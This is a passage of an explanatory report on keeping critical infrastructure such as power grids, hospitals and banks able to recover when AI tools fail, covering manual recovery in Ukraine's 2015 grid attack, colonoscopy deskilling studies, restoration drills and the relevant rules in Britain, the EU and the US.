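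This takes more work because the hospital has to test four methods instead of one, and test again whenever a provider changes its model. Xing and Lin suggest saving money by using more redundancy only when the risk is high. For example, the tool could consult the second provider only when the first model is unsure about a patient, although it would then miss cases where that model was confident but wrong.

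### Whether safety devices cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices cannot make some systems safe. In systems such as nuclear power stations, parts can interact in ways nobody expects. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another with little time or slack for people to intervene. Perrow argued that small faults in such a system will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff are. Each safety device adds parts that can interact, and may encourage managers to run the system closer to its limits.

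One of his examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966 when a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

Some computing failures fit this argument. In October 2025, Amazon's redundant copies of a program interfered with each other and deleted the addresses they were supposed to maintain. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in software, in which each part attempts to stabilise itself after a disturbance and thereby disturbs the others. But they treat this as a design fault that engineers can remove or learn to tolerate. They offer a way to prove that a system will recover from a specified kind of shock, but expect new kinds of shock to reveal new weaknesses.

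Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a different conclusion from Perrow. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. The staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings.

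The disagreement is partly about who should be in charge. Perrow thought unexpected interactions require people on the spot to make decisions, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that no organisation could do both well. The Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carrier crews doing both. Officers gave orders during routine work, but in an emergency authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck could suspend flight operations.

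This evidence has limits. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so their work cannot show how many others behaved the same way and still had accidents. Carriers and air traffic controllers can often stop new work when something goes wrong, as the FAA did in November 2026, which loosens the coupling that worried Perrow. Spain's grid operators had no time to do the same in April 2025.

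Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more dangerous incidents than the high-reliability theory would predict. In 1968, for example, a nuclear-armed bomber crashed near an American early-warning base in Greenland, which it had been watching as a backup in case communications failed. If it had hit the base, commanders might have mistaken the sudden silence for a Soviet attack.

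Both theories can be right about the same safety device. Suppose a service has ten one-hour outages a year. Automatic failover prevents nine of them but causes a 24-hour outage once every five years. Average downtime falls from ten hours a year to about six, but the longest outage grows from one hour to 24. A shop would probably keep the failover, while a hospital that can work on paper for an hour but not for a day might prefer to do without it.

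Amazon employees write in *Analyzing metastable failures* that their resilience mechanisms prevent or reduce the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, but not the rare self-sustaining ones. That is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because companies usually publish a report when a safety device helps cause a major outage and seldom when one prevents it.

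## Manual operation, restart drills and the law

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). Staff restored power to all of them within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A company can recover this way only if its equipment still works by hand and enough of its staff know how to operate it, and automation can make both less likely.

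### Recovery by hand in Ukraine

A distributor normally runs its substations from a control room through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings and sends commands. Operators at the Ukrainian companies disconnected the infected workstations and servers, Insurance Journal reported. Field crews switched substations from automatic to manual mode and reclosed the breakers, according to SANS, which trains cyber security staff. Service returned in three to six hours, depending on the area. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) reports that 30 substations at the distributor Kyivoblenergo were disconnected for three hours.

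The breakers still worked and the high-voltage grid that fed the substations was still running, so the crews had a much easier task than a black start. In a black start, they would have had to build up a grid from a few small power stations.

After the cyber attack on Ukraine's grid, power returned before normal operation did. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* notes that the grid operators remained constrained for a substantial period. Without remote control, someone has to be at the substation to switch a breaker.

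The speed of such a recovery depends largely on the number of crews. If a crew needs an hour to reach a substation, close its breakers and check the result, 20 crews can reconnect 50 substations in three hours, while five crews need ten hours. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock then takes 150 people a day, working eight-hour shifts. A company that cut its field staff because remote control made them unnecessary may be unable to restore service quickly, even if it knows exactly what to do.

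SANS praised the Ukrainian operators but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. Its 2026 survey of industrial companies gives a rough idea of how widely they use AI in this work. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of the organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26 per cent could write data or commands to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection.

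In another 26 per cent of cases, respondents did not know whether the AI could do this. Such a system often combines an AI platform, a cloud host and the equipment maker's controls, and no supplier documents what the combination can do. A company that doesn't know what its AI can do cannot work out which tasks its staff would have to take over if the AI stopped. The survey covers industry in general, so the shares may differ for power grids.

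### Two studies of doctors who used AI

Colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, provides the most direct measurements of whether people lose a skill after AI takes over part of it. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies, by date, to be done with or without the AI. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

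Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, the rate was 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

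The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing. It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

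A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial had already appeared when Sánchez searched for studies, but Sánchez did not include it among the nine on which the review mainly rests.

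| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| When researchers measured unaided work | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size, or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 millimetres |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

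The two results conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI has gone. Their trial also did not count very small growths, so it would have missed a decline in finding them. The Norwegian result is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent.

An operator whose AI tool fails suddenly is more like the Polish doctors, who were using the AI one day and working without it the next. The Norwegian figures are averages over months in which doctors could get used to working alone again, but in an emergency the first few hours matter most.

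### How far this applies to a control room

Pilots are a closer comparison than doctors, because they supervise automatic equipment and occasionally have to take over from it. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors cite *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. In that experiment, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice affected their precision more than total flying experience did.

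Another simulator study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), looked separately at how sixteen airline pilots handled the aircraft and how they thought about the flight. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

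The same distinction applies to a power grid. Field crews open and close switches by hand during ordinary maintenance, so they will probably keep that skill. Controllers decide which switches to close, in what order and with how much load, and an AI tool that recommends those steps would take over those decisions. The Ukrainian crews needed both skills, and their controllers had been making such decisions themselves until that afternoon.

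The result may be different in infrastructure. A doctor may perform several colonoscopies a day, while a controller may never restart a dead grid in their career, so AI has much less skill to erode. Controllers also work in teams and follow written procedures, which can make up for what one person has forgotten. Measurements of controllers' skills before and after they start using AI would be more useful than these comparisons, but few exist.

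### What a useful drill tests

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in a simulator. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their colonoscopies after the tool arrived, and their unaided results still fell. If the AI caused the fall, time without it was not enough to prevent it. Drills probably also need to show people what they missed, which ordinary work on an AI-free day does not do.

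A drill for a grid control room could begin with the loss of an AI tool that recommends how to reroute power. The organisers would record how long the staff took to notice, whether their decisions kept every line within its limits, and how much longer they needed than usual. They should also run a version in which the tool keeps responding but gives bad recommendations. People often accept wrong suggestions from a machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and a drill in which the tool stops working does not test for it.

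The organisers would then cut communications, because controllers who managed well without the tool may have telephoned its supplier or read a manual stored online. Without data links or the public telephone network, they need radios or private lines, printed instructions and crews who know what they may do without orders. This stage should last as long as the company expects its backup batteries to last. In Italy in 2003, the control room lost its first data feed three hours after the blackout, so a one-hour drill would have missed the problem.

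The last stage is a restart with stale data. Crews have changed switches by hand during the outage, but the control system may still show the positions it last recorded. Thapa and colleagues warn that connected tools and automated workflows may keep reusing incorrect or outdated information after a fault, which delays containment. An AI tool working from old switch positions could recommend powering a line that a crew is still repairing.

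Careful record-keeping reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If crews change 30 switches by hand and each paper record has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is only 74 per cent. Staff should therefore have to confirm each position with a fresh reading or a visit before the tool gives advice again. Organisers can test this in a drill by planting one wrong position and seeing whether anyone finds it.

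American grid companies already have to practise parts of this. Under NERC's mandatory standards, the organisations that oversee each region's grid must hold two restoration drills a year, and grid companies must have their black-start units tested at least every three years. Field staff with special restoration tasks must receive at least two hours of training every two years. NERC also runs GridEx, a large exercise every two years in which companies respond to simulated attacks. It publishes general lessons but not each company's performance, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have restored power.

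Real emergencies give better public evidence of how often recovery plans fail. In Italy, only eight of 31 large power station units kept themselves running as planned when the grid collapsed. Several of Spain's black-start attempts failed in 2025, and Microsoft's automated recovery failed in 2026.

Even a small test can reveal a weakness as widespread as Italy's. If planners had tested four of the 31 units, chosen at random, and each had behaved as it did that night, the chance of all four passing would have been about one in 450. But a planned test is less demanding than a real collapse, so some units that failed in the blackout might have passed a test.

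### What the law requires

The binding rules on recovery mostly cover electricity and finance. Lawmakers and regulators did not write them with AI tools in mind, though the financial rules can cover a bank's AI supplier.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity System Restoration Standard (Great Britain) | The national system operator, NESO, with duties for other companies under industry codes | Be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days | Ofgem, the energy regulator, can act against breaches of a licence | Deadline for compliance is 31 December 2026 |
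| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Manage technology risks, report major incidents, test recovery plans every year and plan how to leave important suppliers | National financial regulators | In force; applies since January 2025 |
| DORA's oversight of critical suppliers | Technology companies that EU supervisors designate | Provide information, accept inspections and respond to recommendations | Daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for obstructing supervisors | 19 suppliers designated in November 2025 |
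| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Manage risks, report incidents and test their response to severe disruption | Regulators can give directions, censure a supplier publicly or restrict its services to financial firms | Rules in force since January 2025; no supplier designated by January 2026 |
| NERC restoration standards (US) | Grid operators and owners of black-start units | Keep restoration plans, train staff, hold drills and test units | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation | In force |

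The British standard specifies how quickly supply must return and lets the industry choose the method. A grid could meet it with 40 per cent of demand still unsupplied after a day and some customers waiting longer than seventy-two hours. Spain restored its transmission grid faster than the standard requires in 2025, but it had help from France over ordinary alternating-current lines. Great Britain's links to its neighbours are all direct-current cables, and only some types can supply a grid that has lost all power, so it may have to rely more on its own black-start units.

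A single bank does not know how many other banks depend on the same supplier, so it cannot solve this problem alone, and the EU and British financial rules address it. Under DORA, financial firms must send regulators a register of their technology contracts, and EU supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. The 19 suppliers they chose include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. A model developer could still be affected indirectly if it rents computers from one of the 19.

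Supervisors have limited power over suppliers. They can fine a company for refusing information or an inspection, but their recommendations on how it should run its services are not directly binding. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That threat is hard to carry out against a cloud company that many banks need every day. British regulators have more direct control because they can order a supplier to act, but only after the Treasury has designated it.

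The United States has no comparable regime for AI in infrastructure. NERC's planned rules for data centres address the centres' effect on the grid, but do not cover whether grid staff can work without AI. Guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security's framework for AI in critical infrastructure is also voluntary.

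The US government has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector (SC Media, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*). ARI (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that it should. The report applies three criteria from CISA, the federal agency for infrastructure security: whether a sector's failure would be debilitating, whether existing rules manage its risks, and whether it would benefit from closer coordination.

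Designation would mainly help companies and agencies share information and plan together. It would not by itself require an AI company to test its recovery or a utility to keep manual controls. CISA may also be able to include some companies without creating a new sector. According to CyberScoop, a programme called ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors and quickly arrange meetings about new threats.

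The outages of November 2026 have increased the pressure on Congress. At a panel on 2 December, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee said members felt they had to respond whatever the cause, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. She spoke of reversing cuts to federal agencies and hiring more cyber security staff. More security staff would probably not have prevented the ground stop, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed to a misconfigured router.

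### The case for acting early, and its costs

*Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that the United States should make AI in critical infrastructure resilient now, before changes become too difficult or expensive. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle to control. It also predicts that AI will gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when the technology fails. Its proposals for governments, companies and non-governmental organisations apply established practice for introducing risky technologies.

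The argument about timing is strongest for staff and manual equipment. Within a single budget year, a utility can stop training controllers to work without AI, but it may need many years to rebuild a team with that experience. The argument is weaker for software limits, which a company can often add later.

Pendleton and colleagues also describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid, a stronger claim than current use supports. In the SANS survey, most organisations were not even piloting AI for control or production. But if adoption is still at this stage, acting early would be cheaper.

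The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 narrower recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. They cover basic cyber security, AI for defence and operational resilience. The coalition represents companies that sell security for industrial equipment, so its members would benefit from spending on these measures.

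Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey, recommends placing checks between an AI system and the equipment it controls, Help Net Security reports. The checks would reject settings outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast a setting can change and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. They are relatively cheap because control systems already check human operators' instructions in a similar way. They cannot catch a setting that is within the limits but wrong for the situation.

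Practice without AI has a greater drawback, because patients lose the benefits of AI while it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that worked without AI one day in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 1,000 patients it examined than if it always used AI. Several studies of everyday practice found little or no benefit from the AI, so the real loss may be smaller. Simulators avoid this loss to patients, but the simulators and the staff's time cost money.

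Critics of regulation also worry that it would slow adoption. The SC Media commentary supports designating AI as critical infrastructure but warns against using the designation as a "regulatory hammer" that delays useful systems. It prefers flexible goals to detailed checklists, which can become outdated quickly. Flexible goals are harder to enforce, though, because a company can claim to have met them when no test could disprove the claim. The British restoration standard avoids part of this problem by setting a measurable result.

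*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. In Jackson's view, countries compete over the benefits of AI that remain after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a well-prepared country could overtake one that adopted AI faster. The paper uses scenarios to show that this is possible, but they don't show how likely it is.

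Whether resilience measures save money depends on how much AI failures would cost without them. If the measures cost a country $5 billion a year and halve its losses from such failures, they pay for themselves when those losses would otherwise exceed $10 billion a year. If the losses would otherwise be $30 billion, the country gains $10 billion a year after paying for the measures. If they would be $4 billion, it loses $3 billion. Nobody has a reliable estimate of these losses, partly because operators often do not report where they use AI or when it contributes to a failure.

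techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the British technology industry's trade body, suggests two ways to fill that gap. Government and regulators would map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it, and add AI to the incident reports that companies already file. techUK also points out that most infrastructure companies buy their AI, which gives them some power over suppliers before they sign. A water company could refuse to buy a system until the supplier had documented which commands it can send and had shown the company's own staff running the plant without it.
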